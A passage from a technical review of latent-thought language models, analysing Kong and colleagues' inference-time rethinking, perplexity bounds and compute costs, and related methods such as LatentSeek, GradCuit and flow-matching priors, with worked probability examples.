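| Encoder (variational autoencoder) | 114M | 1.1 | 1.83 |
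| Langevin sampling | 76M | 148.9 | 5.1 |
| Per-instance Gaussian | 76M | 87.1 | 5.61 |

The autoencoder had the same decoder plus a 12-layer encoder. It collapsed even though Kong and colleagues phased in the KL term carefully. Its samples were repetitive, and their generative perplexity was nearly perfect, at 1.1, only because GPT-2-XL could easily predict the repetition. Drawing thoughts from the posterior with Langevin sampling reduced the collapse but produced worse text than the per-instance Gaussian.

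Both methods that search separately for each text did better than the encoder, which fits the explanation. But the comparison included only one encoder, and Bowman and colleagues had already made an encoder-based model use z more by weakening its decoder. The methods also differ in compute, since the per-instance model ran its decoder dozens of times over each text.

Kong and colleagues suggest inferring the means and variances for each text separately and then training an encoder to predict them, though they do not report trying this. This compromise would avoid relying on an encoder that is uninformative early in training, and inference after training would take little compute.

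### Inferring z from a whole text or from a question alone

In training, the 2026 model fits q to the question and its solution together. At test time it has only the question. The same search can still run, but now the fit counts only the question's tokens. The model then draws a thought from the fitted q and the decoder writes a solution. In the notation of the 2025 paper, for a prompt x and a continuation y,

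p(y|x) ≈ E_q(z|x)[p(y|x, z)].

A question can be much less informative about the plan than a solution is. In the pencil problem, the first pupil's sentence made plan A almost certain. If the question's wording is equally probable under plans A and B, reading it leaves them at their prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the search has no gradient to follow towards either plan.

Inference from a question can therefore favour a good plan only if the model has learned which plans go with which questions. In the 2025 models, which have a fixed Gaussian prior, only the decoder can link the two, by using the same coordinates for the question and the solution. In the 2026 model, U can also link them, because a change in z_0 that makes the question more probable can also change the parts of z that matter for the solution.

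Training also doesn't match use, because the decoder learns to write solutions from thoughts that the search has already fitted to those solutions. In the 2025 models, such thoughts held enough information to regenerate web passages almost word for word. At test time the search fits the thought only to the question, so the thought can't contain the same detail, which the decoder may have come to rely on. Measuring how much the correct solution's probability falls when the thought is fitted only to the question would show how serious this problem is.

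One remedy is to update z as the text grows. Kong and colleagues mention refitting it after every new token, but leave that to future work because of the computation required. The 2026 model instead writes a complete trace and then refits its thought vector to the question and trace together.

### Perplexity on web text

The 2025 experiments mostly tested how well the models predict text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens.

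Kong and colleagues trained their models on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data with about 8 billion tokens. The small, medium and large models have 3, 6 and 12 layers and 38, 51 and 76 million parameters. Judging by the vocabulary and hidden size, about 26 million of each model's parameters are token embeddings, which is why the large model has four times the layers of the small one but only twice the parameters.

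On held-out OpenWebText, the small model reached a perplexity of 11.85 and the medium model 10.95, both with 16 inference steps. GPT-2-Large, with 762 million parameters, scored 11.5. The large latent model, with 64 steps, scored 3.05 after training on 3 billion tokens.

The final version of the paper reports that results kept improving as the number of inference steps rose from 16 to 128, with no plateau at 64, though the longer runs needed a learning rate that fell over the course of the search. Kong and colleagues say in their slides that more steps "consistently" help. Increasing the number of thought vectors from 24 to 96 also helped. Adding decoder layers made little difference when the numbers of steps and vectors stayed fixed, probably because embeddings still account for most of the computation in models this small.

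Extra steps can lower the reported perplexity in two ways. They may help training find better weights, or they may only bring q closer to the posterior, which tightens the bound and leaves the model's actual probabilities unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, the ELBO rose from −4.27 after one step to −2.48 after sixteen, while log p(x) stayed the same. Kong and colleagues used about as much inference compute in evaluation as in training, so their results combine the two effects. Scoring one trained model with several numbers of steps would help separate them.

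The models also did well on text from other sources, without further training:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 762M | not given | 30.09 | 34.26 |
| Ordinary model, retrained | 76M | 105 billion | 52.49 | 61.55 |
| Latent, small (16 steps) | 38M | 7 billion | at most 18.87 | at most 19.31 |
| Latent, medium (16 steps) | 51M | 5.2 billion | at most 17.39 | at most 17.32 |
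| Latent, large (64 steps) | 76M | 0.9 billion | at most 3.66 | at most 3.48 |

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA consists of passages from novels. Kong and colleagues scored the texts in separate blocks. The alternative, a sliding window, gives each token more preceding context, and they say it may favour ordinary language models.

### How the KL term pays for a fitted thought

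To score a text, the latent models first fit q to that same text. A blogger writing in *Daily Paper Reading* objected that z must then absorb information from the whole sequence, including the tokens it is supposed to predict. The blogger traced the calculation in the released code, which fits the means and variances and then computes

perplexity = exp((NLL + KL) / number of tokens),

where NLL is the negative log-probability of the text given z. The sum NLL + KL is the negative of the ELBO.

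The objection is right about z, but the KL term penalizes what z absorbs. In the example with x = 2, suppose we concentrate q around z = 2, with a variance of 0.01. The fit improves to −0.58, far above the model's actual log-likelihood for x, −2.46. But the KL term rises to 3.81, so the ELBO is −4.39, much worse than with the true posterior.

In the two-part message, the KL term is the average length of the first part, which sends the thought. A thought that contains the whole text makes the first part long and the second part very short. For any q, the total length averaged over draws from q is at least −log p(x), so the reported figure is an upper bound on the model's perplexity as long as the calculation includes the full KL term. Kong and colleagues label their figures as bounds.

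Averaging a latent-variable model over z also gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the perplexity of 3.05 is correct, the bound implies that the large model, with 76 million parameters, could predict each next token with a perplexity of at most 3.05, given ideal inference of z from the preceding text. It would then need less than half as many bits as GPT-2-Large to encode the same text, which would be extraordinary for a model of this size.

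The text it generates shows little sign of such an ability. When it continued 50-token openings, its MAUVE score was 0.974, only slightly above the 0.955 GPT-2-Medium achieved with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the more probable tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the large latent model had a generative perplexity of 87.1, worse than GPT-2-Large's 60.4, with similar token entropy. Kong and colleagues call the two comparable. One sample about energy policy refers to "renewable sources such as renewable energy, technology based on bad weather".

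These results don't disprove the bound. A model that put half of its probability on nonsense would write nonsense half the time, but over a text of 1,024 tokens this would lower its average log-probability per token by less than 0.001. MAUVE also has little room to improve at these levels, and the search from a short opening may fail to find the thought vectors that ideal inference would.

A more direct test would fit z to the first half of each text and score only the second half, perhaps refitting every 50 tokens. That score would be comparable with an ordinary model's perplexity, and the test would be closer to how someone would use the model to answer a question. Until someone runs such a test, the score of 3.05 is better evidence that the model can encode a known text compactly than that it can predict an unknown one.

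### Fewer parameters, more compute

Kong and colleagues describe their models as more efficient than ordinary ones in parameters and in training data. Their medium model matches GPT-2-Large on OpenWebText with 6.7% as many parameters. But every inference step runs the whole decoder forwards and backwards over the text. With 64 fast steps and one slow one, training takes about 65 times as much compute per token as it would with the slow step alone.

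The large latent model used 32.2 billion floating-point operations (GFLOPs) per training token, 70 times the 0.46 GFLOPs used by the ordinary 76-million-parameter model. The medium latent model and GPT-2-Large differ in size but used about the same compute per token, at 5.52 and 5.32 GFLOPs.

The latent models compare better on total training compute, because they trained on far fewer tokens. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations for each latent model in the table above, against 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for the ordinary 76-million-parameter model. The latent models therefore reached lower perplexity bounds with about 60% of the compute, and the large one used less than 1% of the tokens. The 3.05 result on OpenWebText took longer training, about 9.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which is twice the ordinary model's compute.

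This could be a good trade if high-quality text is scarce and compute is not. Kong and colleagues also found that, after enough training, runs with more inference steps became more compute-efficient than runs with fewer. They tested this only at the scale of GPT-2.

Latent models also need extra compute after training. An ordinary model can score a text in one forward pass, which takes roughly a third of the compute of a training step, but a latent model has to repeat the whole search for the thought vector. By this rough estimate, scoring a text with the medium latent model takes about three times as much compute as with GPT-2-Large, even though the two used similar compute per token in training. The large latent model takes about 200 times as much as the ordinary model of the same size.

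Generation can take less compute, since the model infers z only once from the prompt and a small decoder then writes the rest. Kong and colleagues report that the large model generates text more than five times as fast as GPT-2-Large. They measured this on text written without a prompt, for which the model draws z from its prior instead of searching for it. With a long question and a short answer, the search would take up much more of the total time.

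### Arithmetic from models trained on web text

The 2025 paper also tested the models on GSM8K, without training them on its problems. It scored them by pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts gives the right answer. Even without examples in the prompt, the latent models clearly outperformed the GPT-2 models.

To get five attempts from the latent models, Kong and colleagues inferred z five times and sampled one solution each time, but for GPT-2 they used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations it finds. These often differ by only a few tokens, so they may amount to one or two distinct attempts, while separate random samples can easily give five different answers. Some of the latent models' lead may therefore come from having more varied attempts. Sampling five times from GPT-2 as well would have been a fairer comparison.

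Each attempt also had a 50-token limit. GSM8K-Aug's natural-language solutions average 59 tokens, so the limit would cut off many complete written solutions.

When Kong and colleagues then put five solved problems in the prompt, the smallest latent model did better than two versions of GPT-2-Medium from other researchers, one fine-tuned on GSM8K and one given a search procedure at test time. Larger latent models did better still, and a 12-layer model with 192 thought vectors did best. Learning from examples in a prompt had previously appeared mainly in models the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

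Gradient steps that fit z to the whole prompt are part of how these models learn from it. If z captures something the five examples share, such as their layout or kind of arithmetic, the fit to all of them improves. When the prompt is longer than the 256-token window, z is also the main way the earliest examples influence the answer. Kong and colleagues take the result as a sign that gradient-based inference finds abstract patterns more efficiently.

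But the examples could also help by showing the model what a solution looks like, including where to put the final number and roughly how large it should be. With five attempts per problem and small whole numbers as answers, that alone might raise the score. A simple check would be to give the model examples with the right format but wrong arithmetic. If the score stayed about the same, the model would mostly have been learning the format.

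## Alternating between writing a solution and refitting the thought

A thought inferred from the question alone can point to the wrong plan, and the decoder then writes a wrong solution from it. Inference-Time Rethinking, which Kong and colleagues introduced with their 2026 model, uses that solution as evidence about the thought. The model refits z_0 to both the question and the solution, writes another solution from the result, and repeats.

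### One question through the loop

The weights stay fixed throughout. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Start q at the prior and take 16 gradient steps to fit it to the question. This gives a first z_0.
2. Compute z = U(z_0) and sample a trace from the decoder, given z and the question.
3. Start again from the prior and take 16 gradient steps to fit q to the question and the trace together. This gives a new z_0.
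4. Go back to step 2 until there are 30 traces. Keep the one with the highest likelihood and read the answer from it.

Kong and colleagues call step 2 "generate" and step 3 "reflect". The one-round version, Rethink-1, answers directly from the thought it infers from the question. The full version is Rethink-30.

Suppose the first trace for the pencil problem is 3+12=15 followed by 15-5=10. Step 3 searches for a thought under which both the question and this trace are probable, without checking whether addition was the right operation. The search could still help, because training questions about boxes of a dozen mostly came with multiplications. It may find no ordinary thought that makes both the question and the addition probable, and settle on a nearby one that fits the question and the final subtraction. From that thought, the decoder may write 3*12=36.

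The refit could also store the mistake, since the thought vectors probably have room for the whole trace. A thought that stores a wrong trace will tend to produce it again. The KL term penalizes storing a wrong trace, but it penalizes storing a correct one just as much.

Thirty rounds take about 480 gradient steps and 30 generations per question, and most of the compute goes into the gradient steps. A rough estimate can assume a 60-token question and a 20-token trace, and count each gradient step as two forward passes, since the weights need no gradients. One refit then takes as much computation as running the network over 2,560 tokens, compared with 80 for reading the question and writing the trace. Over 30 rounds, the 0.2-billion-parameter model does about 65 times as much arithmetic as a 3-billion-parameter model does to write one solution. Even Rethink-1 does about 1.7 times as much as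 the larger model. The difference in waiting time would be smaller, because a gradient step handles all the tokens in parallel. Kong and colleagues report neither timings nor operation counts.

### The coordinate-ascent argument

Kong and colleagues argue in an appendix that each round must improve on the last, or at least do no harm. They treat the trace and the noise as two unknowns and approximate their joint posterior, p(x_r, z_0 | x_q), by a product of two separate distributions, q₁(x_r) · q₂(z_0). The bound to maximise is

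L = E[log p(x_r | U(z_0), x_q)] − KL(q₂(z_0)‖p(z_0)) + H(q₁),

where H is the entropy, which is larger when q₁ spreads over many traces.

Coordinate ascent maximises L over one distribution while holding the other fixed, then swaps. If q₂ puts all its weight on one value of z_0, the best q₁ is the decoder's distribution over traces given that value, which corresponds to the "generate" step. If q₁ puts all its weight on one trace, the best q₂ is the posterior over z_0 given that trace, which corresponds to "reflect". An exact update can't lower L, and L has a ceiling, so L converges. Kong and colleagues offer this argument to justify why more rounds "consistently help".

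The algorithm doesn't make these exact updates. The best q₁ is a distribution over traces, but the algorithm draws one trace and treats q₁ as if all its weight were on it. An unlucky draw lowers L. The algorithm also carries only one value of z_0 into the next round, and for a continuous variable the KL divergence from a single point to a Gaussian is infinite, so L isn't finite. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that point estimates and a limited number of gradient steps make the argument approximate. But a single random trace can be very far from the best q₁, so the guarantee does not apply to the procedure they ran.

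Their formula for the joint posterior also leaves out a factor. By the rules of conditional probability,

p(x_r, z_0 | x_q) = p(x_r | z_0, x_q) · p(x_q | z_0) · p(z_0) / p(x_q).

The appendix omits p(x_q | z_0), the probability of the question given the thought. It also omits this term when computing p(x_q), which therefore equals 1 for every question, because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1. Taken literally, the formula means that the question provides no information about the thought until the model has written a trace. Adding log p(x_q | U(z_0)) to the bound fixes the mistake, and the algorithm already includes this term, since step 3 fits both the question and the trace.

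Even with exact updates and the missing factor restored, the argument would show only that L rises, not that the answers get better.

### An example with two thoughts

Suppose only two thoughts are possible for the pencil problem: given the question, "adding" has probability 0.6 and "multiplying" has probability 0.4. Under the adding thought, the decoder writes the right trace, 3*12=36 and 36-5=31, with probability 0.1 and the wrong trace above with probability 0.9. Under the multiplying thought, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A single attempt is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

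If the model writes the wrong trace, the posterior probability of the adding thought is 0.54 / 0.62, or 0.87, so the trace mostly reinforces the mistake. If it writes the right trace, the posterior probability of the multiplying thought is 0.32 / 0.38, or 0.84. The next round depends on whether the refit draws a thought at random from the posterior or takes the one that fits best. Kong and colleagues' notation suggests a single best z_0, but they fit a Gaussian and do not say whether they use its mean or a random draw.

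| | Draw from the posterior | Best-fitting thought |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from adding to multiplying in one round | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of moving from multiplying to adding in one round | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of right traces after many rounds | 0.38 | 0.33 |

With random draws, the share of correct traces stays at 0.38. The procedure is then Gibbs sampling, which alternately draws the thought and the trace, each from its distribution given the other. If the first thought comes from the correct posterior given the question, every later trace has the same distribution as the first, so the thirtieth is no more likely to be correct.

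Gibbs sampling is also slow to produce different traces, because each round tends to repeat the previous round's thought. In this example, five rounds produce at least one correct trace 73% of the time, compared with 91% for five independent attempts.

If the refit always takes the best-fitting thought, the share of correct traces settles at 33%. This is lower than when the first thought is drawn at random, but higher than the 10% from starting with the thought that best fits the question, which is the adding thought. Refitting can therefore improve later traces if the first search was poor.

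The example also shows that correcting a mistake can require lowering the bound. After an exact update of q₁, and leaving out log p(x_q), the bound is log 0.6 = −0.51 for the adding thought and log 0.4 = −0.92 for the multiplying thought. Exact coordinate ascent with a single best thought would therefore never leave the adding thought. The real algorithm can move to the multiplying thought because it samples one trace, which may happen to be right, but the guarantee of steady improvement rules out that move.

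### Choosing the likeliest trace

After 30 rounds, the search has almost certainly produced a right trace. The probability is 0.96 even if the search starts from the adding thought and always takes the best fit. The model still has to pick out that trace. A rule that keeps the most probable trace given its thought keeps the wrong one, because the wrong trace has probability 0.9 given the adding thought and the right trace has at most 0.8.

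The wrong trace also scores higher under other versions of likelihood in this example. Including the probability of the thought gives 0.54 for the wrong trace and 0.32 for the right one. Averaging over both thoughts gives 0.62 and 0.38. Accuracy on this question would fall from 38% with one attempt to almost zero with 30.

More rounds reinforce whichever trace the likelihood already favors, so a small change in the decoder can reverse the outcome. If the decoder wrote the right trace with probability 0.95 under the multiplying thought, the rule would favor it over the wrong one, and 30 rounds would raise accuracy to nearly 100%.

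Kong and colleagues state this condition. They argue that likelihood can stand in for correctness because their model learned from "near-expert demonstrations", so probable traces tend to be sound. With noisy training data, they write, a high likelihood may just reflect a common error.

GSM8K-Aug only partly meets the condition because its filter lets through solutions that are consistent but wrong. Even good training data would not be enough, because the rule works only if correct traces have higher likelihood than wrong ones for the same question, including questions that are hard for the model. Rethink-1 gets about three quarters of the GSM8K test questions wrong, so its distribution over traces on new questions is far from an expert's.

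Likelihood also tends to favour short traces, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A trace that stops at 3*12=36 has an advantage over one that goes on to subtract the broken pencils. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens would reduce this effect, but Kong and colleagues do not say whether they do this. They also do not say whether they score a trace with the thought that produced it or the thought refitted to it. A refitted thought could make almost any trace look probable, unless the score also includes the KL term.

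### Results on three sets of arithmetic problems

Kong and colleagues tested the model on GSM8K and on two sets of problems from outside its training data, SVAMP and MultiArith. MultiArith has 600 multi-step problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 0.5B | 20.3 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
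| Written chain-of-thought | 3B | 22.7 | 27.3 | 50.2 |
| MARCoS | 2B | 24.1 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Rethink-1 | 0.2B | 25.9 | 47.4 | 63.0 |
| Rethink-30 | 0.2B | 31.5 | 51.5 | 68.0 |

The model solved 416 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions with 30 rounds of rethinking and 342 with one round. This gain of 5.6 percentage points accounts for most of its 7.4-point lead over MARCoS, another model with random continuous thoughts, one for each reasoning step. On the other two test sets, most of the lead was already there after one round. The model's large lead on SVAMP therefore came mainly from its training or its first inferred thought rather than from the repeated refits.

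Every model in the table started from random weights and was trained only on the equation version of GSM8K-Aug. This keeps knowledge from pretraining out of the comparison, but it also makes the 3B model a weak baseline. Six times as many parameters raised the written chain-of-thought score on GSM8K by only 2.4 points, probably because 385,000 short examples are too few to make use of a network that size. With pretrained weights, the 0.5B model scored 41.6% on GSM8K with written steps. The result shows that a small latent model can learn well from a small dataset, but it is weak evidence on whether such a model could match a 3B model with ordinary pretraining.

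Kong and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from the MARCoS paper instead of running those systems themselves. The revised version of that paper is Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*. In the revision, the 0.5B version of CODI scores 16.1% on GSM8K, compared with 2.55% in Kong and colleagues' table. The old figure may have come from a failed run. The correction doesn't change which system is best, but it makes the gap to CODI much smaller.

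Liu and colleagues also report how much their scores vary, with a spread of about one point for MARCoS on GSM8K, but Kong and colleagues don't report this for their own model. Rethink-1's 1.8-point lead over MARCoS could easily be partly chance, but the gains on SVAMP and MultiArith are too large to be explained by chance.

### Four missing comparisons

The gain from 30 rounds could come from better thoughts, or just from having 30 traces to choose from. Kong and colleagues attribute it to iterative refinement, but they report accuracy only for one round and for 30 rounds with selection. These comparisons would help explain the gain:

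| Comparison | What it would test | Gradient steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| 30 independent samples, ranked by likelihood | Whether refitting the thought helps | 16 |
| Majority vote over the 30 traces | Whether likelihood is a good way to choose | about 480 |
| The same loop with a fixed Gaussian prior | Whether the learned prior helps | about 480 |
| Other models with the same compute | Whether rethinking is an efficient use of it | varies |

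The independent samples matter most. The model would fit q to the question once, draw 30 values of z_0 from it, and write a trace from each. If the most likely trace were correct 31.5% of the time, refitting would have added nothing, and the method could drop about 97% of its gradient steps. In the two-thought example, independent samples are better than the loop at finding a correct trace. The result could differ in a real model, because the first search may stop early and refitting may help find thoughts that fitting to the question alone missed.

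A majority vote takes the most common final answer, so different traces that reach the same answer count together, and the correct trace doesn't have to be the most probable one. It would still fail in the two-thought example, where most traces are wrong.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, would be a check that takes even less compute. Choosing the most likely of 30 sampled traces partly approximates greedy decoding. If Rethink-1 samples its trace at random, as in the formula, a single greedy trace may provide some of the 5.6 points.

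Giving every model equal compute could change the ranking. By the rough estimate above, the 3B model could write about 260 solutions to the same question with the compute Rethink-30 uses, since it needs to read the question only once, but each of the other models had one attempt. Kong and colleagues present extra inference compute as a way to improve a model separately from adding parameters, but the table compares a small model that uses a lot of inference compute with larger models that use very little.

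A plot of accuracy after each round would also help. If the thirtieth trace were right more often than the first, before any selection, the refits would be improving the thoughts.

### Searching with a reward

Kong and colleagues propose replacing likelihood with a signal of whether the solution is right. The signal could come from a verifier that evaluates a thought before the decoder writes anything, or from an outside check such as a compiler. The KL term would keep the search close to the prior, where the decoder works well. They have not tested this on their model, but other groups have tried similar searches in pretrained language models.

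The method they cite is LatentSeek, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Seek in the Dark*. A pretrained model first writes an ordinary solution. LatentSeek keeps the final-layer hidden states for an opening part of it, for example the first 20% of the tokens, and searches over them. There is one state for each token and no learned prior, so these states differ considerably from Kong and colleagues' thought vectors.

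In each round, the model converts the states back into tokens, continues the solution from there, and grades the result itself with a score R between −1 and 0. The state for token t then moves in the direction

R · ∇ log p(x_t | z_t).

Since R is never positive, this step makes the token just written less probable, or leaves its probability unchanged if the score is 0. The update pushes the model away from an opening that led to a bad solution, but doesn't point it towards a good one. The search stops when the score passes a threshold or after a set number of rounds, typically 10.

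Li and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for the final answer in a box, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.4% with one solution to 83.3% with LatentSeek. Best-of-N, which samples several solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, reached 80.5%, and majority voting reached 75.8%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, LatentSeek scored 64.6%, compared with 60.8% for one solution and 61.2% for each of the two sampling methods.

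The average gain on GSM8K depends heavily on one model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 50.2% to 78.5%, while Qwen2.5 with 14 billion rose from 92.0% to 92.5%. The same Llama model scored 69.1% with one solution when the prompt asked for a different answer format. Some of its gain probably came from formatting the answer correctly, since Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting in some of their tests.

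Two of their controls suggest that the reward matters. Adding random noise once to the hidden states did not improve accuracy. Giving every solution a score of −1 lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 63.0% with the second answer format, close to the 61.6% for one written solution. However, the reward both steers the search and determines when it stops, and a constant score removes both functions. Without a signal to stop, the model may abandon a correct solution.

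They also tried a perfect reward, which was 0 if the answer matched the official one and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose to 90.2% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH-500, averaged over both formats. These figures are close to pass@k, because the search can continue until it produces an answer that matches the official one. The right answer often turns up during the search, but a system in real use would not have the official answer to check against.

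### How well LatentSeek held up in later tests

In *Thinking on the Fly*, Ye, Liang and Shan (2025) reran LatentSeek on the same Llama model and found that its GSM8K accuracy depended strongly on the prompt. It scored 83.7% with one answer format, as in the original paper, but 53.2% with the other, where Li and colleagues had reported 78.5%.

In *GradCuit*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), who include some of LatentSeek's developers, later compared it with majority voting on five models with two answer formats. Majority voting slightly outscored LatentSeek on GSM8K in both formats, at 86.6% against 86.3% and 82.9% against 81.0%. On MATH-500, LatentSeek led by 2.3 points in one format and trailed by 7.9 in the other. LatentSeek's original advantage may have depended on majority voting having so few samples. Li and colleagues had matched the number of samples to LatentSeek's number of updates,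 which averaged only about one per question, and majority voting is of little use with fewer than three samples.

GradCuit itself inserts the adjustable vectors at a middle layer, after the question. Every later token can attend to them, so the gradient from the whole solution reaches each vector. Yu and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and measured average accuracy over five models and three sets of problems:

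| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written chain-of-thought | 60.5 |
| With an added phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning | 62.0 |
| With random changes to the phrase's vectors | 64.2 |
| With changes guided by the reward | 66.6 |

Only 2.4 of the 6.1 points come from following the reward's gradient. The added phrase and the random changes account for the rest. In a separate comparison on three of the models, GradCuit with random changes averaged 60.6%, about the same as LatentSeek's 60.3% with its reward. A search can therefore gain a lot by trying different vectors, even with little guidance about which direction to move in.

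Ye and colleagues avoid writing a solution in every round by using the model's confidence as the reward. Their method adds placeholder tokens to the prompt and adjusts the tokens' vectors to make the model's next-token predictions more concentrated. With Llama 3.1, it scored 81.3% on GSM8K, compared with 76.9% for ordinary written reasoning. Adding untrained tokens without any search gave 80.7%, so the search added only 0.6 points. They acknowledge that confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness, and likelihood has the same weakness. In the two-thought example, the decoder is more confident under the adding thought, so a search for confidence would choose it.

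### A classifier trained on right and wrong thoughts

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a small, separate classifier to predict from a model's intermediate states whether its answer would be right. Their main tests used Huginn-3.5B, which starts from random noise and runs it through the same block of layers 32 times before it writes the answer. Different noise can lead to different answers, so the noise plays a role similar to that of z_0. They sampled five attempts for each training problem and trained the classifier on the 32 intermediate states from each attempt.

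At test time, the method samples several sets of intermediate states and favours those with high classifier scores. If π₀(z) is the model's ordinary distribution over these states and r(z) is the score, the target distribution is proportional to

π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

This distribution maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. A smaller β gives the classifier more weight, and as β approaches zero the method becomes best-of-N.

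Du and colleagues include the KL penalty because the classifier makes mistakes, and best-of-N tends to select thoughts that the classifier overrates. In the two-thought example, weakening the penalty raises accuracy if the classifier is right but lowers it if the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives each thought its true chance of success, 0.1 for adding and 0.8 for multiplying. Accuracy then rises from 38% to 61% with β = 0.5, and to 80% with β near zero. If the classifier swaps the two scores, accuracy drops to 20% with β = 0.5 and to 10% with β near zero.

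On GSM8K, the method raised Huginn's accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while majority voting reached 33.3%. Du and colleagues also applied it to ordinary language models, using the models' hidden states at different layers. It raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters from 30.6% to 53.4%, while majority voting reached 41.7%. These experiments resemble the test of independent samples missing from Kong and colleagues' paper, but with a trained classifier in place of likelihood. Huginn's gain of 5.9 points is about the same as the gain from rethinking, and the method required no gradient steps at test time. But the models and training data differ too much to tell which method would work better on the same model.

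The classifier can seem better at choosing between attempts than it is. On SVAMP, it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but Huginn's accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. One likely reason is that most questions were either easy or hard for the model, so its attempts at a given question were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising hard questions, but it can improve the final answer only if at least one attempt is right and it can tell that attempt from the wrong ones.

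The same requirement applies to outside checks. A calculator can confirm that 3*12=36, but it will also confirm that 3+12=15, because both equations are correct. It would catch arithmetic mistakes but miss a wrong choice of operation, which is the kind of mistake that a search over plans is supposed to fix. A compiler with a good set of tests does better, because a program built on the wrong plan will usually fail some of them. Word problems have no such tests, so a reward for Kong and colleagues' model would probably have to come from a trained verifier, which would make some errors.

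## Sampling the thought from a prior conditioned on the question

Searching for a thought takes many gradient steps for every new question. Other systems do most of this computation during training. A network learns the question-conditioned prior, p(z|x_q), from many questions paired with thoughts that solve them, then samples a thought for a new question without computing gradients. For the pencil problem, the network should usually produce a thought for "multiply, then subtract" and occasionally one for "count the full boxes first".

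The network needs example thoughts to learn from, but training sets contain only text. These systems therefore first train an autoencoder on written traces and use its codes as the examples.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement in *PLANNER* to write more varied paragraphs. An autoencoder condensed each text into a few vectors, a diffusion model learned how those vectors are distributed, and a decoder wrote the text token by token. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in small steps, and flow matching is a closely related method. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, writes that continuous diffusion for text was popular in 2022, nearly disappeared after 2023 as methods that work on discrete tokens replaced it, and has recently returned. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, describe a newer system that pauses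 while writing, refines a plan by diffusion, and then continues.

### From traces to codes to answers

The encoder is a language model that reads a trace followed by a few extra tokens. Its final hidden states at those tokens give the means and variances of a Gaussian q(z|x_r), and a draw from q is the code. The decoder, a second language model, has to rewrite the trace from the code. Training minimises

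−E_q[log p(x_r|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x_r)‖N(0, I)).

With β = 1, this would be the negative ELBO. The two main systems, LaDiR and FLaRe, both set β to 0.00001. The loss then barely penalizes storing information in the code, so posterior collapse is unlikely. But the codes may be distributed very differently from a standard Gaussian, and a separate prior has to learn their distribution.

Flow matching trains that prior. Let z* be the code of a training trace and z_0 a draw of Gaussian noise. For a time t between 0 and 1, mix the two:

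z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · z*.

As t rises, z_t moves in a straight line from the noise to the code at a constant velocity, z* − z_0. The flow model v reads the question, t and z_t, and learns to predict this velocity by minimising

‖v(z_t, t, x_q) − (z* − z_0)‖².

To sample a thought for a new question, the model starts from fresh noise and repeats z ← z + v(z, t, x_q)/S for S steps, raising t by 1/S each time. FLaRe normally takes 20 steps. The same network then generates the answer from the question and the finished thought, so its training loss also includes the negative log-probability of the correct answer.

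Following a predicted direction in steps avoids the midpoint problem that Deng and colleagues had with 30 + 25 and 25 + 30. Suppose a thought's code is a single number, either 1 for plan A, with probability 0.8, or −1 for plan B, with probability 0.2. At t = 0, the noise carries no information about the code, so the best prediction under squared error is the average code minus the noise, or 0.6 − z_0. A single full step from any starting noise then ends at 0.6, which is the code for neither plan. With smaller steps, z_t starts to carry information about which code the path is heading for, and the prediction becomes more precise. The table gives the end points for two starting values, assuming ideal predictions.

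| Steps | Starting from 1 | Starting from −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

With very many steps, all noise values above −0.84 end at 1 and the rest end at −1, so the two plans appear in the right proportions. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Predicting the code directly with squared error solved 46.0% of the problems, and flow matching solved 73.5%.

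Unlike the transport map U in the 2026 model of Kong and colleagues, a flow can also run backwards, from a thought to its noise. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, use this to compute how probable a thought is under the prior in a model of general text. In the notation above,

log p(z) = log N(z_0; 0, I) − ∫ ∇·v dt,

where the integral runs along the path and adds up how much the flow spreads out nearby points. The calculation takes many passes through the network, but in principle it could rank several thoughts before the model writes anything.

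In practice, LaDiR and FLaRe do not sample faithfully from the prior they learn. Both use classifier-free guidance, which needs a second prediction made without the question. The model then follows

v(no question) + 4 · [v(question) − v(no question)],

which exaggerates whatever the question changes. If the average code is 0 over all questions and 0.6 for this one, the first step heads for 2.4, beyond either plan. Guidance usually trades variety for a closer match to the condition. It also doubles the number of passes, so 20 steps take 40.

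### LaDiR: one block for each sentence

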